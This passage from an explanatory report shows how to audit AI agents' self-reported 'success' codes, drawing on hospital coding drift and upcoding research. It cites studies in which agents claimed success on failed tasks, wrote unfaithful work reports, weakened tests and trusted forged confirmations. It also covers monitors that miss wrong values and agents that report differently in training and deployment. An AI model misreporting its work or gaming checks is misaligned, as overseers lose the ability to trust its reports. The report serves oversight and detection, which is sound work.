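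Timing can make an agent's codes wrong, as it did with influenza. If an agent reports "success" at 6 p.m. and the full set of tests runs overnight, the report can't reflect the results. The reporting system should let a late result correct the reported code, and should keep the original so that an auditor can see how often this happens.

### When the reference is wrong

Every figure above depends on the reference being right. Campbell and colleagues judged the risk of bias from the reference to be high in 125 of the 280 studies. The delirium study used a chart review method that detects only about 74% of cases, so its 46% figure for the code's sensitivity is probably too high. Earlier studies had reported 3–12%. Chuen and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the reference, because a bedside assessment also detects delirium that was never recorded in the chart.

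Reviewers may also disagree with each other. Before their main review, Januel and colleagues had both nurses read the same 50 charts. The nurses' agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.60 and 0.79 for 16 of 30 conditions, but values ranged from −0.04, slightly worse than chance, to 1.00, perfect agreement. The nurses discussed the results and trained further. In the main review, only one of them read each chart, which took about 45 minutes. The researchers could not find 979 of the 4,500 charts they had selected. Missing records may well differ from the rest, so an overseer should report missing traces as an audit result rather than quietly replace them.

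Agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that they are right. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) studied 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Three people labelled 100 runs as correct or incorrect, and their agreement was 0.877 on a version of kappa for several raters. Gurram also wrote a program that checked each run against what the tools had returned. The program's results differed from the majority label on 18 of the 85 runs it could assess. Gurram compared those 18 runs with the tools' recorded output and found that the program was right in 16, the raters were right in none, and two were ambiguous.

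The raters had judged the agents' answers against short descriptions of the task, such as "Event deleted", which don't show whether an event was really deleted. In eight of the disputed runs, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. The answer key supplied with the tasks also contradicted the request the agent had received in 360 of the 945 tasks that could be checked, so Gurram rebuilt it from the requests.

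### Checking an agent's own verdict

The closest agent equivalent of the influenza study is *CodeActionBench* (2026), in which agents controlled a robot by writing code. When an agent finished or gave up, it had to report either success or failure in a set field. A separate program checked whether the robot had done the task, and the agent never saw the result. The tests covered one set-up with OpenAI's Astra model and two with Anthropic's Opus, with 75 attempts each. The following calculation uses the published percentages.

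| Set-up | Successes reported as success | Failures reported as success | PPV of "success" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 54 of 55 | 3 of 20 | 95% |
| Opus, reference set-up | 36 of 37 | 13 of 38 | 73% |
| Opus in Claude Code | 30 of 34 | 11 of 41 | 73% |

The agents nearly always recognised their successes, and most of the harmful errors were failures that they reported as successes. With only 20 to 41 failures per set-up, the exact rates are uncertain. PPV also depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. If the Opus reference set-up were given easier tasks and succeeded at 90% of them, but still claimed success in 34% of its failures, its PPV would rise from 73% to 96%. A vendor's PPV from easy test tasks is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the code will be on hard ones.

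The rate of false claims was far higher in other robot tests. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming it had completed the task, and OpenAI's Codex 70.9%. In a separate comparison, telling an agent when one of its actions had failed reduced this share only from 87.5% to 81.2%. An agent can carry out each action correctly and still fail the task, so checking single actions can't replace checking the outcome.

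Agents also check their own work against the wrong standard. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines 45 failures by an agent using the model Kimi K3 on difficult computing tasks. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and each time it stated that it had verified every requirement. In one case the agent had to reproduce the picture from a games console. It compared frame 60 from its own model of the console with frame 40 from the finished design, found no difference, and reported perfect output. The official test then rejected the picture. The agent did make a comparison, so a reviewer who looked only for evidence of checking would have found some.

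The best figures for written reports come from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The study compared every claim in reports from real conversations between programmers and coding agents with the record of the work up to that point. Of 435 randomly sampled reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. One unsupported detail in a long report was enough to count, so 37% is not the share of reports that gave the wrong status. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than the blind re-coding in Malaysia.

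Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated success. In one example, a user complained that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. But the new code discarded every command because each one began with a comment, and the user discovered this only after restarting the server. The agent had edited the code, so a list of changed files would have supported its report.

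The researchers then built a detector from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the types of error they had found. It scored 93% on a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when given a one-line request. The same team wrote the detector's instructions and the labels, so some of that gain may reflect a shared definition of "unfaithful". Still, a detector of this quality could read every trace, while a person taking 45 minutes per trace would need about 750 hours for the maintenance agent's 1,000 tasks.

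The trace may contain false evidence. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. The researchers' software intercepted the request and sent back a forged success message. The agent declared the task finished without checking the order. An auditor who read the trace would see a submitted return and a confirmation, and would probably agree with the agent. Only the order's status in the shop's system shows that the return never happened.

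The best way to check an agent's code is against the state of the system the agent was supposed to change, using the trace to explain how the system reached that state. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) recommends that software take the status from trusted events in the system wherever it can, and treat the agent's own report as supporting evidence. It also cites an audit by Advani in which false reports of success were about ten times rarer in the one setting where an independent simulator could verify the result.

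### Errors that pass every format check

A schema check takes almost no effort, but it is not a substitute for an audit. Gurram tested how much such a check can detect. In each run, software intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one value with another that was valid but wrong. For example, it changed a request for London's weather to one for Manchester's, and the agent received the wrong city's weather and carried on.

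Gurram compared 1,085 of these runs with runs of the same task by the same model without the change. The error rate was 74.5% with the change and 52.4% without it. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call failed the schema check, the rates were 71.0% and 26.3%. The agents rarely noticed the wrong city or repeated the call. Most of the seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may notice more often.

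The monitor in this study stopped a run after a second call that broke the schema or returned an error. It fired on 3.2% of 374 runs with a wrong value and on 3.5% of the same tasks without one, so it could not detect the errors. This doesn't depend on the age of the models, because "Manchester" is a valid city even when it is the wrong one. The monitor would have had to compare the city in the call with the city in the user's request, and Gurram suggests checks of this kind.

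Gurram's own checking program is an example of a useful trace audit. It checks whether the agent called the right tools, passed values that match the request, left the system in the right state, and took the values in its answer from the right results. It then gives the run a code for the first problem it finds. Of the 286 runs that went from right to wrong when the value changed, 157 received the code for wrong values in a call. In 135 of those, the answer also contained unsupported values, but the code records only the earlier fault. An auditor who wants to know what to repair should record every fault.

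### How many records to check

The company with the maintenance agent has 860 reports of "success", and 60 of them conceal a problem. Suppose a reviewer opens 50 at random and recognises every problem in them. On average the sample will contain 3.5 of the 60 cases. The chance that it contains none is roughly

(800/860)⁵⁰ = 0.027,

or about 3%. The exact figure is 2.4%, because the reviewer doesn't open the same trace twice. Rarer problems are much easier to miss, as the exact figures show.

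| Traces opened | Chance of missing all 40 weakened tests | Chance of missing all 20 side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 30% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 8% |
| 150 | under 0.1% | 2% |

A sample of 50 will therefore almost certainly show that something is wrong with the "success" code, but three times in ten it will contain no sign that the agent causes side effects. These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every problem. If the reviewer recognised only 74%, as the chart method did for delirium, the chance of finding none of the 60 would rise from about 3% to 7%.

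When a sample turns out to be clean, the rule of three gives a limit on what could remain. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of *n* clean records in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately

*r* = 3/*n*.

If a reviewer reads 50 traces and finds no errors, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6%, which would mean some 50 hidden problems among the 860 successes. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 clean traces, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000, more than the agent has produced. Random sampling therefore can't rule out rare but serious misconduct with a reasonable amount of reviewing. If a program can test for something directly, such as an edit to a test file, it should do so on every task.

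Measuring a rate takes more records than finding a problem. Azzeri and colleagues wanted to be within 5 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. The usual formula for this is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²,

where *e* is the permitted error and *p* is the expected rate. The cautious choice of *p* is 0.5, which gives 384 records. For a group of only 860, a standard correction reduces this to 266. But a margin of 5 points is of little help when the rate in question is 7%.

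Sensitivity needs the largest samples, because only true cases count towards it. *Field testing a new ICD coding system* needed 3,000 charts to detect a 10-point difference in sensitivity, even for common conditions such as heart attacks, which were expected in about 13% of charts. If the maintenance agent's list gains the code "completed with deviation", and 6% of tasks really are deviations, an auditor who wants 50 of them for a rough estimate has to read more than 800 traces.

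Results from a random sample can be applied to the whole, unlike results from records a reviewer picked because they looked suspicious. HFMA's *Boost for accuracy but coding errors remain* reports that the Audit Commission's reviewers found £9 million of payment errors in £200 million of hospital work. From this the commission estimated that about £1 billion of the £21 billion spent in the same specialties had been paid incorrectly.

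Reviewers can find more errors per hour by picking suspicious records, if their method of picking works. Gurram's monitor, which also looked for numbers in the answer that no tool had returned, stopped 186 runs by GPT-4o-mini that the checking program could assess. In a comparison run without the monitor, the model got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong, while 186 tasks chosen at random would have contained about 130 wrong answers. Some of the gap may be chance, because a model often gives different answers on different runs. But a reviewer who opened only the traces this monitor flagged would probably have found fewer errors than one who chose traces at random.

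## Detecting drift in what a code means

An audit measures how accurate a code was in the months its records came from. That result goes out of date if people or agents start to use the code differently. One such change is code creep, a drift towards wider or more serious use of a code without a matching change in the facts, whatever the motive.

### How a code widens one case at a time

Kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood, so doctors diagnose acute kidney failure from a rise in creatinine. An earlier expert definition required at least a 1.5-fold rise. In 2007 another expert group published a definition that required a rise of only 0.3 milligrams per decilitre. For a patient whose normal level is 1.0, that lowered the threshold from 1.5 to 1.3. A doctor who made this diagnosis at 1.3 in 2013 was following a published definition, and the coder was right to code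 what the doctor wrote. An auditor who read the chart would agree with both of them, even though the code now covered patients it would not have covered in 2005.

The meaning of the maintenance agent's "success" code could widen in the same way. Suppose the overseer accepts "success" for a task in which the agent skipped a test that fails at random. Skipping a slow test then seems similar enough to accept, and later so does skipping one that fails for an unknown reason. Each report resembles an earlier accepted one, so a reviewer who judges by current practice will pass it.

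A single audit can't detect drift in what a code means, because it measures the code's accuracy only once. *Sepsis trends* (Rhee and Klompas, 2020) describes a study of sepsis in American hospitals from 1979 to 2000, a period in which recorded cases quadrupled. The researchers checked the codes against the records of 72 patients at one hospital and found a positive predictive value of 89%, but they did not test whether the codes' accuracy had changed over the 22 years.

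Without an independent measure, it is hard to tell why a code is being used more often. In Australia, the number of hospital stays with a sepsis code rose from 36,628 in 2002–03 to 131,826 in 2020–21. Kumar and colleagues suggested an ageing population, greater awareness and a revised coding standard as possible reasons, but could not tell how much each contributed. In their editorial *Sepsis and the theory of relativity*, Klompas and Rhee (2016) compare such work to measuring "a moving and uncertain target with a moving and uncertain measuring stick".

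### Holding the criterion still

One way to detect drift in what a code means is to compare the code with a criterion that stays fixed. Rhee, Murphy and colleagues (2015) did this in *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, using records from two Boston hospitals. They took all 191,695 adult stays from 2005 to 2013 in which a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a sign that the doctor suspected an infection. For each of seven kinds of organ failure, they compared the billing codes with a criterion based on laboratory results or treatment, and applied the same criterion to all nine years. The criterion for respiratory failure was at least two consecutive days on a ventilator, and the criterion for kidney failure was a creatinine peak of at least 2.0 mg/dL and at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline.

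The kidney codes changed the most. The two rows marked "calculated" in this table follow from the published counts and rates.

| Acute kidney failure | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays that met the criterion | 3,144 | 2,338 |
| Stays with the code | 2,857 | 4,924 |
| Code, criterion met (calculated) | about 1,860 | about 2,040 |
| Code, criterion not met (calculated) | about 990 | about 2,880 |
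| Sensitivity | 59.3% | 87.5% |
| PPV | 65.2% | 41.5% |
| Average creatinine rise behind a code | 1.99 mg/dL | 1.49 mg/dL |

Kidney failure increased by about 70% when counted by codes but fell by about a quarter when measured by the fixed criterion. There were about 2,070 more codes in 2013 than in 2005, but only about 180 more patients had both the code and a creatinine rise large enough to meet the criterion.

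A PPV of 41.5% means that 58.5% of the coded patients did not meet the study's criterion. Many of them probably had a milder kidney injury, because the researchers chose thresholds strict enough that almost any doctor would accept the cases that met them. PPV here reflects how often doctors used the code for patients who did not meet the criterion, but it also depends on how many patients did. If doctors in 2013 had coded the same share of true cases as in 2005, and the same number of other patients (about 990), PPV would still have dropped to about 58%, because fewer patients met the criterion. The rest of the drop came from doctors coding more patients who did not meet it.

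Other codes drifted differently. The number of shock codes at least tripled and their sensitivity rose, but their PPV did not change significantly, which suggests that hospitals were coding cases of shock they would previously have left uncoded. For respiratory failure, sensitivity rose from 40.0% to 54.6% while PPV fell from 80.8% to 70.5%. The codes for a low platelet count were the only ones that did not become more sensitive, and Rhee and colleagues note that this condition was not on Medicare's list of major complications, which affect payment.

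Stays with suspected infection and a code for at least one of the seven kinds of organ failure rose from 575 to 885 per 10,000 hospital stays, or 54%. By the fixed criteria, they rose from 896 to 952, or 6%. The codes still missed many cases in 2013, so the coded rate could keep rising for years without any change in patients' health.

### Better results from milder cases

When milder cases join a category, the average outcome in that category improves. In Boston, mortality among patients with an organ-failure code fell from 17.9% to 14.7%, but among patients who met the fixed criteria it barely changed, from 14.1% to 13.8%. A hospital manager who saw only the first pair of figures might have attributed the drop to better treatment.

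Deaths among coded patients rose even as their death rate fell. Multiplying the rates gives about 103 deaths per 10,000 hospital stays in 2005 and about 130 in 2013. So the category gained 310 patients and 27 deaths per 10,000 stays, or about one death for every 11 extra patients. The extra patients were at much lower risk than those already in the category, so they lowered the average death rate.

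Rhee and Klompas call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a 1985 paper on cancer statistics. Moving cases from one category to another can improve the average in both. Suppose the maintenance agent's list includes "completed with deviation". At first the agent uses it only for the 40 weakened tests, which each take an engineer 6 hours to repair. It reports the 20 unrequested side effects, which take 1 hour each, as "success". Later it reports the side effects as deviations too.

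| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Success" reports | 820 | 800 |
| Average repair time per "success" | 1.5 minutes | 0 |
| "Deviation" reports | 40 | 60 |
| Average repair time per "deviation" | 6 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Total repair time | 260 hours | 260 hours |

Both averages improve, although the agent's work is as bad as before. In this case its reporting has become more honest, so dilution is not in itself a sign of cheating. An overseer can guard against dilution by watching totals for all tasks, because moving a case between categories doesn't change those totals.

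Dilution can easily make an intervention look successful. Rhee and Klompas mention a health system where sepsis mortality fell by more than half after a campaign to improve care, but the number of sepsis cases it counted doubled. Some of the improvement may have been real, but the mortality rate alone can't show how much.

Adjusting for difficulty doesn't help if the difficulty rating comes from the same codes. Hospitals often report a mortality index, which divides actual deaths by the number expected from how ill the patients were. *Impact of documentation on interpretation of administrative data* (Antonios, 2016), a letter about the Boston study, cites hospitals where training doctors to document complications raised the number of expected deaths. The index therefore improved, although actual deaths did not change. An agent that rates the difficulty of its own tasks could produce the same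 effect, so the overseer should get that rating from another source.

### Sepsis codes in other hospitals

Researchers have found gaps between codes and clinical data in many places besides the two Boston teaching hospitals. *Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, sepsis, and medical coding* (Thomas, Jafarzadeh and colleagues, 2015) examined 62,261 admissions in St. Louis from the first week of each month between 2008 and 2012. It compared sepsis codes with a clinical definition that required both bacteria in the blood and signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse.

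The largest comparison is *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017), whose trend analysis covers 7.8 million hospital stays from 2009 to 2014. Its clinical definition required a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics (fewer if the patient died or moved to a hospice or another hospital) and evidence that an organ was failing. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar definition to 13.5 million stays in public hospitals.

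| Hospitals and years | Yearly change by sepsis codes | Yearly change by clinical definition |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis, 2008–2012 | +9.7% | −5.7% |
| United States, 2009–2014 | +10.3% | +0.6% (not significant) |
| Hong Kong, 2009–2018 | −4.0% | +2.8% |

In the national study, the share of clinically defined cases that received a sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%. That alone would have raised the number of codes by about 22% over five years, but the number grew 10.3% a year, or 63% in total. Most of the extra codes therefore probably went to patients who did not meet the clinical definition.

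Hong Kong's codes drifted the other way, falling in use while the disease became more common, so an overseer should watch for movement in both directions. The researchers suggest that the causes were a lack of dedicated coding teams and training, and hospital funding that does not depend on codes. Drift isn't inevitable, though. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* found no substantial change in the accuracy of sepsis codes at a small group of German hospitals between 2015 and 2017, although two years is a short time for a slow drift to show.

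St. Louis is also an exception to the pattern of dilution. The share of coded patients who died did not change significantly, even as the number of codes grew by nearly 10% a year. The newly coded patients seem to have been about as ill as the earlier ones, and Thomas and colleagues attribute the rise in codes to more accurate records. But their clinical definition covered only a fraction of sepsis cases, because many patients with sepsis have no detectable bacteria in their blood.

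### When the criterion drifts too

A criterion's effect can change over the years even if its wording doesn't. High blood lactate is a sign of sepsis, and the national study included it when counting cases for a single year. The researchers left it out of their main trend analysis because doctors were ordering more lactate tests each year, which would find more high results. With lactate included, sepsis appeared to grow by 3.5% a year instead of 0.6%.

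Outcomes can also shift between categories. In-hospital deaths among clinically defined cases fell by 3.3% a year, but discharges to hospices rose by 6.3% a year. Deaths and hospice discharges combined did not change significantly. An agent's failure rate could fall similarly if the agent handed more of its difficult tasks to a person before those tasks failed.

For an agent, a criterion based on user complaints shares lactate's weakness, because the number of complaints depends on how many people look. Tests that the agent chooses to run have the same weakness. A criterion should use evidence that the system collects for every task, whatever the agent does.

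Some overseers will want to use a model as the criterion. Despraz, Matusiak and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*, did this at Lausanne University Hospital, which had introduced a programme to improve sepsis care. Among stays that included a participating ward, the share with a sepsis code rose from 2.62% to 4.48%, while the share that an algorithm flagged as sepsis stayed at 9.2%. Coding did not change significantly in wards outside the programme, which makes it more likely that the programme caused the rise. An overseer could make the same comparison by leaving some agents on an old set-up.

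The algorithm found only 62% of confirmed cases in internal tests, and 27% in a small test on one ward. A model that misses cases can still reveal a trend, but only if it makes the same mistakes every month. The overseer should therefore score the whole series with one frozen version of the model and rescore the old tasks if that version has to be replaced.

### A monthly chart for "success"

The overseer of the maintenance agent can follow the Boston method. The first step is to write down a criterion that a program can apply and store it where the agent has no write access. For example, the criterion could be that the finished code passes the original tests and the agent changed no files outside the task. The criterion has to be strict and stay the same, but it doesn't have to define good work perfectly.

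Each month, the overseer applies the criterion to a random sample of all tasks, not just those coded "success". If a program does the scoring, it can cover every task. Otherwise, the samples will usually be too small to show slow drift in one month. With 50 "success" reports, a PPV of 93% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 93% to 89%, the overseer needs about 750 "success" reports from each period.

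The chart should show the number of "success" reports, the number of tasks that met the criterion, and the code's sensitivity and PPV. In the following invented example, the agent handles 1,000 tasks in each period, and the share it reports as "success" rises from 86% to 90%, either because it has begun to report 40 partly done tasks as "success" or because it now finishes those 40 tasks.

| | At first | Looser code | Better work |
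|---|---|---|---|
| "Success" reports | 860 | 900 | 900 |
| Tasks that met the criterion | 800 | 800 | 840 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPV | 93% | 89% | 93% |

A dashboard of codes would show the same improvement in both cases. PPV would distinguish the two cases, and so would the gap between the first two rows, which grows from 60 to 100 in one case and stays at 60 in the other. Sensitivity wouldn't, because the agent already reports every good result as "success".

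The last line on the chart should show the average quality of the tasks coded "success", on a scale with more than two values. In Boston this was the creatinine rise behind each code. For the agent, it could be the share of the original tests that pass. A yes-or-no criterion misses changes that don't cross its cutoff, such as a drop from 95% to 60% in the share of tests passed by partly done tasks coded "success".

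If people do the scoring, their standards may drift along with the agent's. The Hong Kong study shows a good way to check for this. Two doctors reviewed 50 randomly chosen records from each of ten years, without knowing how the clinical definition had classified them. An agent's overseer can also hide the dates and mix some traces from the first month into every later batch. If reviewers start to pass old traces that they used to fail, their standards have changed.

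### What a model update does to the series

Hospital codes drift slowly because thousands of people change their habits at different times. If a model's weights are fixed between updates, an agent's use of its codes may stay steady for months and then change suddenly when somebody replaces the model or edits its instructions. It could still drift slowly if the tasks change, or if the agent uses its own past reports as examples.

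England's hospitals had such a jump in April 2017, when NHS Digital, the national health data body, changed its guidance on coding sepsis. The new guidance put more emphasis on listing sepsis first when, for example, a patient had pneumonia with sepsis. *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* (Atkin, Pankhurst and colleagues, 2022) reports that admissions with sepsis as the main diagnosis rose from 8,335 in March to 13,470 in April. The yearly total rose from 71,400 to 179,760.

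A year later, new guidance left the order of the codes to clinical judgement. The total fell to 135,140, still nearly twice the original figure. Reversing an instruction may therefore not return counts to their earlier level, and an overseer who goes back to an earlier prompt should check the codes again.

The jump also made hospitals harder to compare. Some reported higher sepsis mortality after the change, which led to investigations, while others reported lower mortality and credited their own programmes. Atkin and colleagues could not separate any hospital's improvement from the national shift. A company that updates its model and adds a review step in the same week will have a similar problem, and would do better to make the changes one at a time.

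An agent's overseer can run the old and new models on the same batch of tasks before switching, which gives a comparability ratio like the one statisticians used when American death records changed codes. The overseer should also check both sets of results against the fixed criterion, since a new model may report more successes because it is better at the work. The chart should mark the date of every update and break the line there. If a vendor updates the model without notice, a sudden jump may be the first sign.

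### Better reporting or looser reporting

Suppose the agent's "deviation" reports double in six months, while the number of tasks that fail the fixed criterion stays the same. If sensitivity has risen and PPV has held steady, as with the shock codes in Boston, the agent is probably reporting more of its real deviations. If PPV has fallen and sensitivity has not risen, the agent is using the code more loosely.

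The kidney data are the difficult case. Sensitivity rose and PPV fell because Boston's hospitals were missing fewer serious cases and also coding many more mild ones. The chart shows both changes, but not whether the mild cases should have been coded. Each may have been a real injury that doctors would have overlooked in 2005 or a trivial change in a blood test, and both lower PPV equally.

To tell whether the agent is reporting more fully or the code "deviation" has widened, someone has to read the cases that have the code but don't meet the criterion. A reviewer can take some from the first month and some from the latest, with the dates hidden, and judge them all against the original written definition. If the recent cases fit it as well as the early ones do, the agent is reporting more fully. If they fit it less well, the code has widened, and the overseer has to decide whether the wider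 meaning is more useful. An overseer who keeps the wider meaning should update the written definition and give the list a new version number.

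## What happens when codes carry rewards or penalties

Low platelet count, the exception among the Boston codes, suggests that payment may have contributed to the spread of the others, although one condition is weak evidence. Anyone planning to reward an agent for its codes should first estimate how much reward a false code could bring.

### When a false code pays

Let *g* be what the reporter gains by choosing a false code over the true one, *p* the chance that an audit catches it, and *F* everything the reporter loses if that happens. On average, the false code pays whenever

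*g* > *pF*.

Suppose a hospital gains $2,000 by coding a complication that the patient did not have, and the payer audits 5% of stays. The hospital's loss when caught must exceed $2,000/0.05, or $40,000, to make the false code unprofitable. If auditors recognise only 74% of the false codes in audited stays, the loss must exceed about $54,000.

The same calculation applies to an agent in training. If it earns 1 point for "success" and 0.3 for "partial", reporting a half-finished task as "success" gains it 0.7 points. With 5% of reports audited, the penalty for a false report has to exceed 14 points to deter this.

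| Share of reports audited | Penalty needed for a $2,000 gain | Penalty needed for a 0.7-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200,000 | 70 points |
| 5% | $40,000 | 14 points |
| 20% | $10,000 | 3.5 points |
| 100% | $2,000 | 0.7 points |

Repaying the $2,000 counts towards the penalty but isn't a deterrent by itself. A hospital that only has to return the money when caught still gains an average of $1,900 per false code. Yet repayment is the usual outcome. Joiner, Lin and Pantano (2024), in *Upcoding in medicare*, explain that Medicare takes back the overpayment if the hospital made an honest mistake, and reserves fines and prison for intentional fraud. Deterrence therefore depends on proving intent, which is hard to do from a code.

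Even 14 points deter only an agent that is certain its work is incomplete. If the agent thinks there is a probability *q* that it finished the task, "success" earns an average of

1 − 0.05 × 14 × (1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.7*q*,

which beats the 0.3 for "partial" whenever *q* is above zero. To make the agent report "success" only when it is at least 90% sure, the developer has to set the penalty at 140 points. Penalties of that size would also fall on honest mistakes, and an agent that is 85% sure would report "partial" for work that is probably complete.

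Rare, large penalties are also a poor training signal. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, and if auditors check 5% of reports, they have a 36% chance of missing all of 20 false ones. A developer can check far more reports during training than after deployment, but an agent that can tell training from deployment may report differently in each.

### Norms, ambiguity and effort

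Most people don't lie every time they would benefit from it, although the calculation assumes they do. Pongpirul, Walker and colleagues (2011), in *A qualitative study of DRG coding practice in hospitals*, interviewed 43 staff at ten Thai hospitals, where the insurer penalized bad codes by reclaiming the money. Most of those who discussed adding codes without evidence in the doctor's summary thought that a coder should not do it.

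A coder at a small private hospital, however, said that if she expected the payment to fall short of the cost of care, "I would add more codes than what the doctors wrote." Staff at her hospital were among those who had endorsed the rule.

Her example also shows why "false code" is not definite enough for the calculation. She would add a code for anaemia if the doctor had prescribed iron. Her motive was money, but a patient taking iron may well have anaemia, and an auditor who opened the chart would find some support for the code. Whether this is upcoding depends on whether upcoding is defined by motive or by the facts.

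Clearer rules can reduce the number of ambiguous cases. Medicare's auditors used to object to many hospital stays because the patient could have had the same care without admission. In the 2014 financial year, Medicare introduced a test: an admission generally counts if the doctor expects the patient to need care across two midnights and the record supports this. According to figures Joiner and colleagues compiled, payments for unjustified admissions fell from 9.39% of hospital payments in 2013 to 2.97% in 2015. They read this as evidence that many of the earlier errors came from complicated rules and changing medical practice rather than fraud. But a clear threshold also gives people a target, and some hospitals may have begun to keep patients for a second night to meet it.

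The calculation also leaves out effort. A coder who earns the hospital more money by finding complications will search the chart harder, and some of the complications will be real. An agent that gets more reward for "success" may do better work, or it may put that effort into weakening tests in ways that are harder to notice. The second response lowers *p*, so the overseer can't treat the chance of detection as fixed.

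Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody uses it to reward or punish. The law doesn't specify how much less reliable, or how soon. Researchers have spent four decades trying to measure both for hospital payments.

### DRG creep from 1981

Simborg warned of the problem in 1981, two years before Medicare began to pay by diagnosis-related group (DRG). His article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* called DRG creep "a new hospital-acquired disease" and defined it as "a deliberate and systematic shift in a hospital's reported case mix" to improve its payments. The Norwegian health directorate later defined the term more favorably, as more complete coding that raises the average payment weight.

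In *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior*, Mahgoub, Aljaber and colleagues (2026) reserve "upcoding" for intentional moves to better-paid categories and use "DRG creep" for any drift towards higher coded severity, including drift that comes from better records. The distinction is useful, but few data sets can show which has happened, because a payment record contains the code and not the reason for it.

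An early study by Hsia, Krushat and Fagan compared Medicare codes with the medical records and found that 61.7% of the errors favoured the hospital. Careless mistakes should favour the hospital and Medicare about equally, so the imbalance suggests that something was pushing the codes towards higher payments. The errors raised the average hospital's case-mix index, the average payment weight of its patients, by 1.9%.

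Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990), in *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index*, recoded 7,887 charts to explain why the national index rose between 1986 and 1987. About two-thirds of the rise was real, because hospitals were treating more complex cases. Most of the rest came from more complete coding, and some from changes in the grouper program. *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?* (1991), by the same researchers, found that real change explained only half of the next year's 3.3% rise, which cost Medicare $1.5 billion. Creep was therefore substantial from the start, but attributing the whole increase to it would have overstated it by a factor of two or three.

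### Two-thirds of the growth, or half a percent of payments

*Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024) examines about 37.9 million discharges from Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington and Wisconsin between 2011 and 2019. Discharges at the highest level of coded severity rose by 41%, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 people. The paper estimates that they would have risen by 13% if coding habits had stayed as they were in 2011, given the changes in patients, lengths of stay and hospitals. It attributes the other 28 percentage points, about two-thirds of the growth, to coding.

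The share they attribute to coding is therefore a remainder, and the 28 points would include any increase in patients' illness that the researchers' variables did not capture. This is a good reason to treat the figure as an upper limit, as the "up to" in the title suggests. Most research on the subject has this weakness. *Methodologies to Measure Upcoding in Provider Settings*, by Levin, Crespin and colleagues, reviewed 39 studies and found that most inferred upcoding from how intensively hospitals coded, without comparing the codes with a reference.

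Crespin and colleagues also use "upcoding" more broadly than Mahgoub and colleagues, accepting that it sometimes accurately reflects how ill a patient is. RAND (2024), the research institute where most of the team worked, said further research was needed to find out how much of the upcoding was fraudulent.

Random audits give a far lower figure. Each year, reviewers for Medicare's error-testing programme check whether the records for about 50,000 randomly chosen claims support the payments. Joiner and colleagues used the results for 2010 to 2019 to estimate that upcoding averaged 0.53% of hospital payments, or $656 million a year nationally. Crespin and colleagues estimated that changes in coding since 2011 were worth $4.6 billion from Medicare in 2019, about seven times as much, though their data covered only five states.

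The auditors may miss some upcoding, as Joiner and colleagues acknowledge, but the two figures also measure different things. Auditors check whether the record supports the code, while Crespin and colleagues examine whether hospitals would have given a similar patient the same code in 2011. A mild kidney injury that meets a newer, wider definition passes the audit but still adds to the growth in coding, so an overseer who pays for codes needs both checks.

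The audits also show that some codes are easier to inflate than others. Upcoding came to 2.43% of payments for doctors' services, more than four times the hospital rate. Doctors mostly bill for visits by complexity or length, which leave less evidence than a diagnosis does. Medicare had also tightened its hospital codes in 2007–08, so a chronic illness such as diabetes could no longer raise a payment by itself. The hospital had to document an acute problem, such as gangrene in a diabetic patient's foot. Rewarding an agent for "all original tests pass" is safer than rewarding it for "difficult task completed", because a program can verify that the tests pass.

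Mahgoub and colleagues found little comparative research. Only six studies from 2010 to 2025 met the standards of their systematic review, and they filed only two of those under coding. One was the five-state study. The other measured whether Chinese hospitals performed fewer unnecessary heart procedures under DRG payment, which is a question about treatment. The reviewers did not formally grade the certainty of the coding evidence and advise readers to regard it as very low. Yet elsewhere they list strategic coding among the conclusions that deserve "higher confidence", which is hard to reconcile with that advice. Given the chart reviews, it is reasonable to be fairly confident that payment affects coding, but much less confident about any particular percentage.

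### Do codes follow the price?

If money drives coding, coding should change when prices change. Norway's public hospitals are a good place to test this, because they all have the same price list and the state changed the prices often. Many Norwegian DRGs come in pairs, with a higher price for patients with complications than for patients without.

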